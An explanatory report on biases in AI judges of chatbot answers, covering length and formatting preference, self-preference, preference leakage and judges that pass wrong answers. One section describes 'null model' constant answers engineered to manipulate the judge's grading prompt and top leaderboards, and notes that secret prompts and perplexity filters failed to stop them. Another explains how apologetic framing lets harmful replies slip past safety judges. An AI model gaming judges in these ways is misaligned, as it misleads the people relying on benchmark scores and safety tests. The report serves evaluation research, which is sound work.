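An alternative correction calculates a system's win rate separately for questions where its answer is longer and questions where it is shorter, then averages the two. This method was far easier to fool, and the same trick raised the system's score by 40.8 points.

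The correction assumes that evaluators want to compare systems as if their answers were equally long. If a system's answers are longer because they cover more of what the user needs, the regression may discount some of that advantage as well.

### One answer to every question

Length control adjusts for one preference that the judge shows on ordinary answers. Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested deliberate attempts to deceive the judge, using "null models", programs that ignore the question and always return the same text. A person would not choose such a text over a real answer.

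They began with simple appeals to the judge, such as a statement that the response met every criterion and deserved a high rating. These won less than 1% of AlpacaEval comparisons. They then engineered a constant answer, without using the benchmarks' questions, that interferes with how the judge handles the grading prompt. The table compares its scores with those of the best verified systems on each leaderboard before October 2024. The judge throughout was a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo.

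| Benchmark | Constant answer | Best verified system |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 9.55 out of 10 | 8.96 out of 10 |

In Arena-Hard-Auto, a judge compares each system's answers to 500 prompts with those of an older GPT-4. The highest previous scores on AlpacaEval, both from unverified submissions, were 78.5% with length control and 77.6% without. The constant answer scored above the previous best with length control and slightly below it without.

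Length control made the result worse, raising the constant answer's score by almost ten points. The answer was short, so the regression attributed some of its losses to brevity. An earlier version gained even more, rising from 59.5% to 76.8%. The answer was also designed to win in either position, so judging every pair in both orders would not reliably catch it.

The experiment shows that a system can top these benchmarks without answering any of the questions. It does not show that any system on the leaderboards cheated. Anyone who read the constant answer would notice it at once, but few people read the hundreds of outputs behind a published score. Zheng, Pang and colleagues also combined their method with GPT-3.5's real answers and reached win rates above 90% with open judges. These combined answers would be harder to spot.

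It also limits what the 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena can show. Among systems built to answer the questions, a higher win rate usually meant a better chatbot, but that relationship does not hold for an output designed to win.

Two possible defences failed. The first was to keep the judge's real instructions secret and publish only reworded versions. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, an answer developed on the reworded versions still won 92.1% of length-controlled comparisons under the real instructions. The second was to filter out text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. A filter loose enough to pass all of the baseline's answers also passed an answer that scored 76.8%.

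### How strong is verbosity bias now?

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (2023) found that two of the three judges it tested almost always preferred an answer padded with repetitions. Recent studies disagree about how much of this bias remains.

Norman and colleagues audited 21 judges and found almost no verbosity bias. For each judge, they calculated the correlation between the difference in length of two MT-Bench answers and the judge's verdict. The highest value was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini, and 17 judges were below 0.005. They conclude that validation no longer needs to focus on verbosity bias for ordinary pairwise judging, though they warn that they used only one rubric and had switched off the models' extended reasoning.

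Soumik measured length bias with 50 pairs of answers written for the test. Each pair had a short answer, averaging 64 words, and a longer rewrite, averaging 178, that was meant to elaborate without adding facts. An unbiased judge should declare a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to +1. All five of his judges were also in the audit, so the results can be compared directly. The last column gives the same kind of score for formatting.

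| Judge | Length correlation (Norman and colleagues) | Bias towards longer answer (Soumik) | Bias towards markdown (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the only judge with a noticeable preference for shorter answers in one study, but it had the highest of these five length correlations in the other, so the two studies were clearly not measuring the same thing.

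Soumik concludes that verbosity bias varies by model family. There is good evidence that individual judges differ, but little that families do, because two of the five judges come from Google and the other three families have only one judge each. Claude's −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one, which could be chance. Also, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the pairs, and in 16 of the 50 its "expanded" version was shorter than the original.

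He also tested whether these judges favour answers simply because they are longer. In 25 further pairs, he cut a thorough answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version was more complete. All five judges preferred the longer version in at least 88% of cases. They can identify useful detail, but three of them also give credit for detail that adds nothing.

Multimodal judges, which grade answers about images, also show the bias. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested five of them on pairs of answers that had the same meaning but differed in wordiness. The judges were more vulnerable to this than to a change in the order of the answers, and some strongly favoured the wordier text. The size of such a gap depends partly on how much padding the researchers add, an amount that has no equivalent when they swap the order.

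### Why the measurements differ

A correlation over ordinary answers mixes the effects of length and quality. An unbiased judge will show a positive correlation if longer answers are often better, and a biased judge may show none if they are often worse. Norman and colleagues say they follow Dubois and colleagues in measuring verbosity bias this way, but the AlpacaEval regression, unlike a simple correlation, includes separate terms for system quality and instruction difficulty.

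Padded pairs keep the content roughly equal, so differences in quality can't offset a preference for length. As with position bias, judges may rely on length mainly when they see no other difference. *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of models that grade spoken answers, found that every judge significantly favoured the longer answer in pairs that people had rated as ties. This bias hardly changed the ranking of systems, however, because ties made up only about 20% of the data and no system benefited more than the others.

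This dilution does not fully explain the audit's figures. Suppose people rate 24% of pairs as ties, as in Soumik's sample of MT-Bench, and a judge has a bias of +0.40 on those pairs and none elsewhere. Its overall bias would then be about 0.10, which is 40 times the correlation reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two scales are not identical, but that cannot easily explain such a large difference.

The correlations are also suspiciously close to zero. If length had no effect, 4,782 independent judgments (2,391 pairs in both orders) would typically still produce a correlation of about 0.01 in either direction by chance, but the median across the 21 judges is 0.003. Pooling the two orders could cause this. Swapping two answers reverses the sign of the length difference, so if a program records which answer won rather than which position won, each consistent pair contributes two opposite results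 that cancel out. The audit's definition does not specify how the verdicts were recorded, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

The studies measure different quantities, so they do not strictly contradict one another. But the padded pairs give better evidence about whether a judge rewards length for its own sake, and on those pairs several recent judges still do. An evaluator who needs to know whether a particular judge does this should test it on padded pairs.

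### Formatting can matter more than length

Soumik found an even stronger preference for markdown, the markup chatbots use for headings, bold text and lists. He showed the judges the same content as markdown and as plain prose, in both orders. Four of the five judges strongly preferred the markdown, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored only +0.10.

Headings and lists can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for them is not necessarily a mistake. To check, Soumik and one other person compared 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it on 97% of the same pairs and Claude Sonnet 4 on 83%. The two people agreed on only 53% of pairs, which suggests that the choice made little difference to them. With only two readers, the human figure is uncertain by about 13 points either way, but even 70% would be well below Gemini's rate.

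The preference for markdown also varied by subject. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the markdown version every time. On creative writing, their scores fell to +0.25 and zero, respectively, and GPT-4o preferred plain prose. Some of the preference may reflect markdown's real usefulness in technical answers. Any system that formats its answers this way would still have a large advantage on a benchmark of technical questions.

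### Which changes to the prompt helped

The same study compared several ways of prompting a judge. Requiring a step-by-step analysis before the verdict reduced formatting bias the most. The markdown score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, but both judges still had a strong formatting preference.

No method reduced verbosity bias in all the judges. Step-by-step analysis left Gemini 2.5 Pro at +0.40 and moved GPT-4o from −0.04 to +0.26. Soumik suggests that a more elaborate prompt may lead the judge to treat the longer answer as more thorough.

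In a combined method, the judge analyzed the answers step by step, scored them on five criteria, and compared each pair in both orders, with conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%, but made no significant difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. Claude's markdown score also rose slightly, to 0.73, and its length score went from −0.12 to +0.14, so better agreement with people does not show that a prompt has removed a bias.

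The best prompt also depends on what is being judged. In each pair of answers in the LLMBar benchmark, one is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Step-by-step analysis raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%. Judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts conflicted lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%, because a tie is always wrong on this benchmark.

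A judge model's built-in reasoning mode may help more than prompting it to reason. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), models gave more consistent verdicts under every bias tested when their reasoning mode was on. Without reasoning, average consistency was lowest for verbosity, at about 74%. For the other biases, it rose from 83–91% without reasoning to 91–94% with it.

Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same format before judging, or telling the judge to disregard formatting. Conversion is more reliable because it removes the formatting differences instead of relying on the judge to ignore them. The 2023 MT-Bench prompt told judges to ignore length and order, but they still showed both biases. When formatting is part of the task, such as when a user asks for a table, conversion can remove something the judge should assess.

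### When the judge decides whether an answer is harmful

Developers also use AI judges in safety tests. They typically send a model harmful requests, often disguised to get past its training, and have a judge label each reply as harmful or safe. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that the measured success of such attacks depends on the evaluator, as well as on the number of attempts and the defences in place.

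The names of the errors change here. In safety testing a "positive" usually means that the judge has found harm, so a false negative is a harmful reply that the judge labels safe. It is the same mistake as accepting a wrong answer, which earlier sections counted as a false positive. If *h* is the true share of harmful replies, the share that the judge reports is

*h* × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − *h*) × false-alarm rate

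Suppose 10% of system A's replies are harmful and the judge misses 10% of those. Ignoring false alarms, the measured rate of harmful replies is 9%. System B gives harmful replies 12% of the time but opens them with an apology and a warning, and the judge misses 40% of those. Its measured rate is 7.2%, so the more dangerous system appears safer.

To correct both results, the developer has to measure the judge's false-negative rate separately for each system, using replies written in that system's style. If the developer had measured it only on replies like system A's, the correction would raise system B's figure from 7.2% to only 8%, when the true figure is 12%.

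The biases towards length and markdown described above were measured on judges that choose the better of two answers, so the size of these biases does not carry over to judges that look for harm. An evaluator can test a safety judge by taking replies that people have confirmed as harmful and rewriting each one with an apology, a formal tone or different formatting, while leaving the harmful content intact. Any change in the false-negative rate comes from the style.

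A result of zero harmful replies needs the same caution, because it means only that the judge detected none. People should read a random sample of the replies it labelled safe, and the sample has to be fairly large. If 1% of those replies are harmful, a sample of 100 will contain no harmful ones about 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 5% of the time.

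## Judges that favour their own output

A judge that picks its own answer over another model's may be right, since strong models often write better answers. A high rate of self-selection therefore doesn't prove bias unless the evaluator knows which answers were better. Swapping the order of the answers or padding them can't establish that, so the evaluator needs gold labels or a good substitute.

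### Deserved and undeserved preference

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared the verdicts of eight AI judges with the votes of Chatbot Arena visitors. The table covers pairs in which GPT-4 judged one of its own answers against another chatbot's.

| People's verdict | GPT-4 chose its own answer | GPT-4 chose the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer is better | 1,852 | 108 |
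| The other answer is better | 160 | 118 |

GPT-4 chose its own answer in 90% of these comparisons, and people chose it in 88%, so most of the preference was justified. The bias appears when the comparisons are split by which answer people preferred. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the comparisons where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% of those where they preferred the other one. Wataoka and colleagues define self-preference bias as the difference between these two rates, which was 0.52 for GPT-4, the highest of the eight judges.

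The bias added only about two percentage points to GPT-4's win rate because GPT-4 rarely deserved to lose. Against an equally strong model, the same two rates would give GPT-4 a win rate of 76% instead of the 50% it deserved.

Even this table does not prove that GPT-4 favoured answers because they were its own. The pairs that a strong model loses may be close calls, or questions that it misunderstood both when answering and when judging. A judge that had written neither answer might do badly on them too.

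### Recognition or familiarity

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) provided the first controlled evidence that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 2,000 news articles, half from XSUM and half from CNN/DailyMail. Each model then saw its own summary beside one by another model or a person. It had to pick the better summary in one prompt and identify its own in another.

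GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. The models tested also preferred their own summaries too often for quality to explain every preference. If two models each prefer their own summary in 60% of the same pairs, at least one is overrating itself, because the two models can't each have written the better summary in 60% of the pairs.

To test whether models prefer their own summaries because they recognise them, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With 500 training articles, both exceeded 90% accuracy, and across the fine-tuned models, self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship. In another test, false labels naming the author reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on XSUM but had no clear effect on CNN/DailyMail.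 The researchers caution that the correlation alone does not show that recognition causes the preference.

Wataoka and colleagues proposed a simpler cause. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, and judges may favour any text that is predictable to them. The researchers grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with people's. Most judges favoured the more predictable answer, several more strongly than people did. When perplexity was equal, four of the six judges in this test treated their own answers much like other answers.

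GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, was not among the six because its developer does not release the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. Predictability may also explain only part of a judge's preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which studied judges comparing answers in different languages, found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference.

### Replacing the judge's mistake with someone else's

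Both explanations assume that the bias is sizeable. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, using a control that the earlier studies lacked. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was inferior and measured how often the judge still voted for it. They then replaced that answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured again. If the judge errs only because the question is hard, it should vote for the inferior answer equally often in both cases, so only the excess for its own answers counts as self-preference.

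| Judge and task | Vote for own inferior answer | Excess over other models' inferior answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics (MATH-500) | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, mathematics (MATH-500) | 28.3% | −2.1 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, exam questions (MMLU) | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| GPT-4, summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| GPT-4, summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

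Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, mostly with models from 2024, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The 10.4% average combines negative values with some large positive ones, so it is a poor guide to any particular judge. Larger models still tended to show more self-preference, and asking judges to reason step by step did not reliably reduce it.

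The last two rows repeat the 2024 summarisation experiment, with gold labels from GPT-5. GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior ones. This undermines the original evidence of self-preference, though the rows are based on only 59 and 104 summaries. The mathematics result for Qwen2.5-72B is based on 20 questions.

The control depends on the two inferior answers being equally bad. A judge might also choose its own wrong answer because it still rates that answer as correct, which would be consistency rather than favouritism. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and the results were similar but less precise. The subtraction could still hide a preference for the judge's whole model family if the replacement came from that family and shared the judge's style.

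### Criteria that a program can check

Newer judges also misgrade their own work when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave 12 judges criteria that a program had already checked. Some were writing instructions from the IFEval benchmark, such as "no commas", and others were tests that code from LiveCodeBench had to pass. For each judge they calculated

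self-preference ratio = false-positive rate on its own outputs / average false-positive rate on outputs of unrelated models

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two were clearly above it. On LiveCodeBench, most were clearly above 1, and GPT-5's ratio was 20.15, although 97% of its verdicts were correct overall.

GPT-5 could have a huge ratio without passing most of its own failures. A very accurate judge seldom passes any model's failures, so even a modest pass rate on its own failed outputs can make the ratio very large. GPT-5's failures may also be harder for it to spot, since it may miss the same bugs when reading code that it missed when writing it. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty and judge quality, but the ratio itself does not adjust for either.

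Shared blind spots and favouritism mislead leaderboard readers in the same way, because both raise the score a judge gives its own output. On HealthBench, which grades medical conversations against human-written criteria, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did. Across all judges, the distortion reached 10 points. The cause matters more when choosing a fix, because hiding which model wrote the code won't help a judge that lacks the ability to find the bug.

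### Measuring the bias on equally good answers

Another approach is to compare only answers of equal quality, so that neither deserves to win. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 AlpacaEval questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10 on five qualities, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. On deliberately difficult cases, three human experts agreed with this classification 79.8% of the time.

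Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones in both orders. The bias score is

bias = share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times − baseline

The baseline uses pairs of answers from other models, with one answer in each pair designated the target. It is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the target both times.

| Judge | Chose own answer both times | Baseline | Bias |
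|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +0.152 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured other models'. Skill at judging did not explain the difference. Of the thirteen models that picked the better answer at least 80% of the time when the quality gap was large, six favoured their own answers by more than 0.08 and four favoured other models' answers by more than 0.08.

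The baseline, as defined, cannot remove a judge's general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. It includes every pair twice, with each answer serving once as the target, so a judge that always chose the more heavily formatted answer would still score exactly 50%. The baseline therefore measures how consistently a judge chooses, and a judge that favours heavy formatting and also writes that way would appear to favour its own output. Separating self-preference from a general preference for style would require knowing how often other judges chose LongCat's answers in the same pairs.

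The definition of equal quality also depends on the preferences of GPT-5 and Gemini. If they overrate Claude's style, for example, Claude may be right to reject answers in that style that they score as equal to others. The study avoided testing the two scoring models themselves, but it did test two Gemma models, which Google develops alongside Gemini.

One way to reduce the bias is to have the judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, instead of making one overall choice, and let the majority decide. This lowered the bias by an average of 31.5% in four highly biased models. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the reduction in the other three must have averaged less than 20%. The judges could still recognise clearly better answers. The method needs only a new prompt, though it costs more to run. Asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes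 made the bias slightly worse.

### Telling the judge whose work it is

In the experiments so far, judges could identify their own work only by recognising it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated a work's actual author from the author named to the judge. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200. The elements were ready-made sentences describing events, characters, settings or styles, so writing style could not reveal which model had chosen them. A simple classifier could still identify the model from its choices half the time, against 10% by chance.

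All ten models scored the resulting 300 sets from 1 to 7 on four qualities, without being told the source of each set. Seven gave their own sets higher average scores. The researchers then excluded two judges that barely distinguished between the sets, with at least 81% of their scores for each quality falling on two adjacent numbers. After the researchers also adjusted for the quality of each model's sets and the strictness of each judge, the remaining advantage was 0.003 points, effectively zero.

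They next paired sets that a judge had rated about equally, one chosen by the judge and one by another model, and showed the judge each set under both labels, "your own selection" and "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points on the seven-point scale compared with the "other" label. Who had actually chosen the set changed scores by only 0.02 points.

Comparison with the unlabelled scores shows the direction of the effect for each judge.

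| Judge | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.34 |

Six of the ten judges both rewarded the "own" label and penalised the "other" label. In a second experiment, judges scored full research proposals, rewritten in a uniform style, from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty scores by 0.24 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12, so general leniency does not explain the label's effect.

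Chae and colleagues see the unlabelled result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because each judge's own choices should have seemed familiar to it. But this is a weak test, because every model used the same ready-made sentences. A bias caused by predictable wording should disappear under those conditions, as it did. The labelled result is stronger evidence against the explanation, since familiarity cannot explain why identical work gets a different score under a different label. The practical advice is to keep authorship out of the prompt, which is difficult when a model revises its own draft, because the prompt often identifies the draft as the model's own.

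### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that it helped to train, which researchers call preference leakage. Developers often train smaller models on answers written by a stronger one, then use the stronger one as the judge. The trained model may have picked up the judge's phrasing, formatting and habitual mistakes, and the judge may then reward them. Pombal and colleagues' definition of self-preference includes favouring models trained on data that the judge generated or curated. Concealing the models' names doesn't remove this bias.

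AlpacaEval's judge and baseline were both versions of GPT-4 Turbo, so any self-preference would have lowered every other system's score. A system trained on GPT-4's answers might have lost fewer points, which would have moved it up the leaderboard even if its answers were no better.

A controlled test needs two teachers and two students. Suppose developers train one copy of a model on teacher A's answers and another on teacher B's, and both teachers then compare the students' answers. If A prefers its own student in 60% of pairs but B prefers A's student in only 48%, the 12-point gap cannot come from one student being better, because both teachers saw the same answers. The gap could come from leakage or from a preference each teacher would have shown anyway, so the developers should also compare the students' answers from before the training.

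*Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the data used to fine-tune a judge affects how strongly it prefers its own answers. A judge and a graded model that learned from the same source could therefore share preferences even if neither had trained the other.

### Why a panel may not help

The usual remedy is to use a judge from another family, or a panel of judges that decides by majority. A panel works well if its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges accepts 20% of wrong answers, and their errors are independent. The panel accepts a wrong answer if exactly two judges accept it or all three do:

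3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The false-positive rate falls by almost half, to 10.4%. If all three judges accept the same wrong answers, it stays at 20%.

Between these extremes, suppose that 10% of wrong answers have a feature that fools every judge, such as confident formatting. On the other 90%, each judge errs independently one time in nine, so each still accepts 20% overall. The panel's false-positive rate is then

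0.1 + 0.9 × (3 × (1/9)² × (8/9) + (1/9)³) = 0.131

| Judges on the panel | Independent errors | Half of each judge's errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% | 20% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 10.0% | 20% |

Adding judges removes only the independent errors. In the middle column, no panel can get below 10%, however large it is. Shared errors also make the judges agree more often, so high agreement within a panel can be a sign of a common weakness.

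Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of five judges from five families on IFEval. The panel was at least as accurate as its members and reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Most of the improvement came from including good judges, and diversity of families mattered less. Using a single judge from outside the graded model's family is also only a partial fix, because that judge may still share the general preference for long or heavily formatted answers.

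Some evidence suggests that AI judges share preferences with the models they rate that people lack. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 25 models describe their own behaviour in a questionnaire and compared their answers with how they behaved in ordinary conversations. Three AI judges rated 2,500 replies, and 151 people rated 300 of them. No judge rated a model from its own developer. On "responsiveness", which covers how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, the models' self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The correlation with the judges' ratings remained after controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks.

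This pattern may mean that judges reward the same idea of a helpful assistant that models use to describe themselves. However, it appeared on only one of five traits, and the difference between the two correlations was barely significant (p = 0.042), with no correction for testing several traits. Contreras calls it "suggestive, not established". It is a reason to check a panel of judges against human judgments, but it does not prove that all judges share this bias.

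He also found that the judges' ratings of verbosity correlated 0.87 with word count, while people's correlated 0.44. Most of that gap may be noise, because the human averages were based on far fewer ratings and had a reliability of only 0.31. Dividing 0.44 by the square root of that reliability, the standard correction for such noise, gives about 0.79.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Self-rating also affects claims about AI progress. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, published an R&D Automation Index that estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings.

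This does not show that the figure is too high, because the studies above measured how judges rate the quality of answers, whereas the index depends on deciding who led a piece of work. The likely direction of any bias is also unclear, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to reject its own answers, while Claude Opus 4.7 gave higher scores to work labelled as its own.

The February figure also limits how large a constant bias could be. If the rater had wrongly credited Claude with 5% of the work that people led, Claude's February share would have been at least 5%. Provided that the same model rated both months in the same way, a fixed error rate cannot explain the rise to 26%. An error rate that grew could explain it, and more of the work may have become ambiguous by August, because it is harder to say who led when Claude writes most of the code and a researcher makes a few important decisions.

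Anthropic could find out by having people who know the projects rate a random sample of tasks from each month without seeing the model's verdicts. A sample of 400 tasks would estimate the August share to within about four percentage points. Several people would need to rate each task to show whether they agree on what "leads" means. If they don't, there is no gold label to compare with the model's rating. Models from other developers could rate the same tasks, and Claude could rate them again with the names of the model and the researcher removed or swapped. If Claude's ratings changed, that would suggest a label effect like the one Chae and colleagues found. If people consistently gave Claude less credit than all the models did, the models would probably share an error, and using a different model as the rater would not fix it.

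## Judges that pass wrong answers

A judge can treat every author alike and still accept wrong answers. It can choose the clearer of two explanations just by reading them, but to check a tax calculation without a reference answer, it must do the calculation itself or go by how plausible the answer looks. Wrong answers from capable models usually look plausible.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that a judge should consider first whether an answer follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and only then its style. People often misjudge correctness too. On hard questions, they may choose the longer or more convincing answer, so a test of correctness needs gold labels that don't depend on anyone's impression.

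### How JudgeBench builds its pairs

JudgeBench contains 350 pairs, each made up of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. All the questions have answers that a program can check. Of the pairs, 154 come from college-level exam questions, 98 from reasoning puzzles, 56 from mathematics problems and 42 from programming contests. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept those it got right only some of the time.

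Because GPT-4o wrote both answers, a judge can't rely on differences in style between models or on recognising its own work. The errors also tend to be subtle, since GPT-4o could solve these problems some of the time. The program sometimes rejected a correct answer for its formatting, so the researchers had a second model check every answer and dropped those where the two disagreed.

The original test shows the judge each pair in both orders and counts contradictory verdicts as failures. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% with one that told it to write its own answer first. A judge that guessed independently in each order would be right both times in only 25% of pairs, so GPT-4o did better than Tan and colleagues suggest when they describe these results as close to random guessing.

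The researchers also asked several models to solve the same problems.

| Model | Overall: solving | Overall: judging | Mathematics: solving | Mathematics: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

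Overall, the models judged answers about as well as they solved the problems themselves, which fits the idea that a judge without a reference answer has to work out the solution. The two abilities matched less closely within individual subjects. In mathematics, errors seem easier to spot than to avoid, while in programming the models could often write a working program but fail to recognise one. Models that reason at length before answering were much better judges. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at its lowest reasoning setting and 80.9% at its highest.

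### Two years of progress, and its limits

Norman and colleagues used the same 350 pairs in their 2026 audit but scored one verdict per pair, so guessing would score 50%. Their 66.7% for GPT-4o is therefore comparable with their results for newer judges, but not with the 56.6% above.

| Judge | Released | JudgeBench score | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 66.7% | 0.309 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 83.8% | 0.603 |
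| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 95.6% | 0.875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 96.4% | 0.841 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 81.2% | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 69.6% | 0.372 |

The best judges cut the error rate from a third to about 4%, even with their extended reasoning restricted. The judges' scores may be slightly too high, because they may leave out pairs on which the judge declared a tie. That would explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro has a higher score than Claude but a lower kappa. If ties were left out, and if the two labels are equally common, Gemini declared a tie on about 5% of pairs and Claude on about 2%. Counting those ties as failures would lower the scores to roughly 92% for Gemini and 94% for Claude, still far above GPT-4o's.

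The improvement does not extend to every new model. GPT-5.4-mini, an inexpensive model that a developer might choose for grading thousands of answers, scored only three points higher than GPT-4o.

These scores also come from judges grading the mistakes of a 2024 model, while judges today often grade answers from models as capable as themselves. Tan and colleagues tested something similar by building 270 more pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. As a judge, Claude scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on its own. The new pairs were somewhat harder for GPT-4o too, but its score fell by less than three points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score might drop similarly on pairs built from its own unreliable answers, and we can't estimate the size of that drop from its 96.4% here.

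JudgeBench also tells the judge something that it would rarely know in practice, which is that exactly one of the two answers is correct.

### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

In *Beyond Consensus* (October 2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues tested judges on single outputs without that guarantee. They collected 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Fourteen models each corrected the programs and wrote feedback for the students, and the same 14 then judged all the feedback. The oldest was GPT-4 and the newest included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the study covers none of the 2026 judges.

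A judge received the assignment, the student's program, the corrected program, the test results and the feedback. It had to list the student's mistakes, compare them with the corrections, and label each piece of feedback valid or invalid. Invalid feedback made an incorrect suggestion or referred to code that the student hadn't written. Human experts spent an estimated 200 hours producing gold labels for the feedback from six of the models, about 6,000 items.

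Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, a false-positive rate above 75%. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. More than a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14 judges, so no vote among them could have caught those.

Overall accuracy hides the problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of invalid feedback is right 90.7% of the time, while a program that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time.

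A judge can even have lower accuracy than another while its verdicts are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback of any judge, 53.5%, but accepted the least valid feedback, 83.8%. On this mix of items, its accuracy would be about 82%, well below that of the program that accepts everything. But it accepts valid feedback 37 percentage points more often than invalid feedback. For a judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of invalid feedback, the difference is only 21 points.

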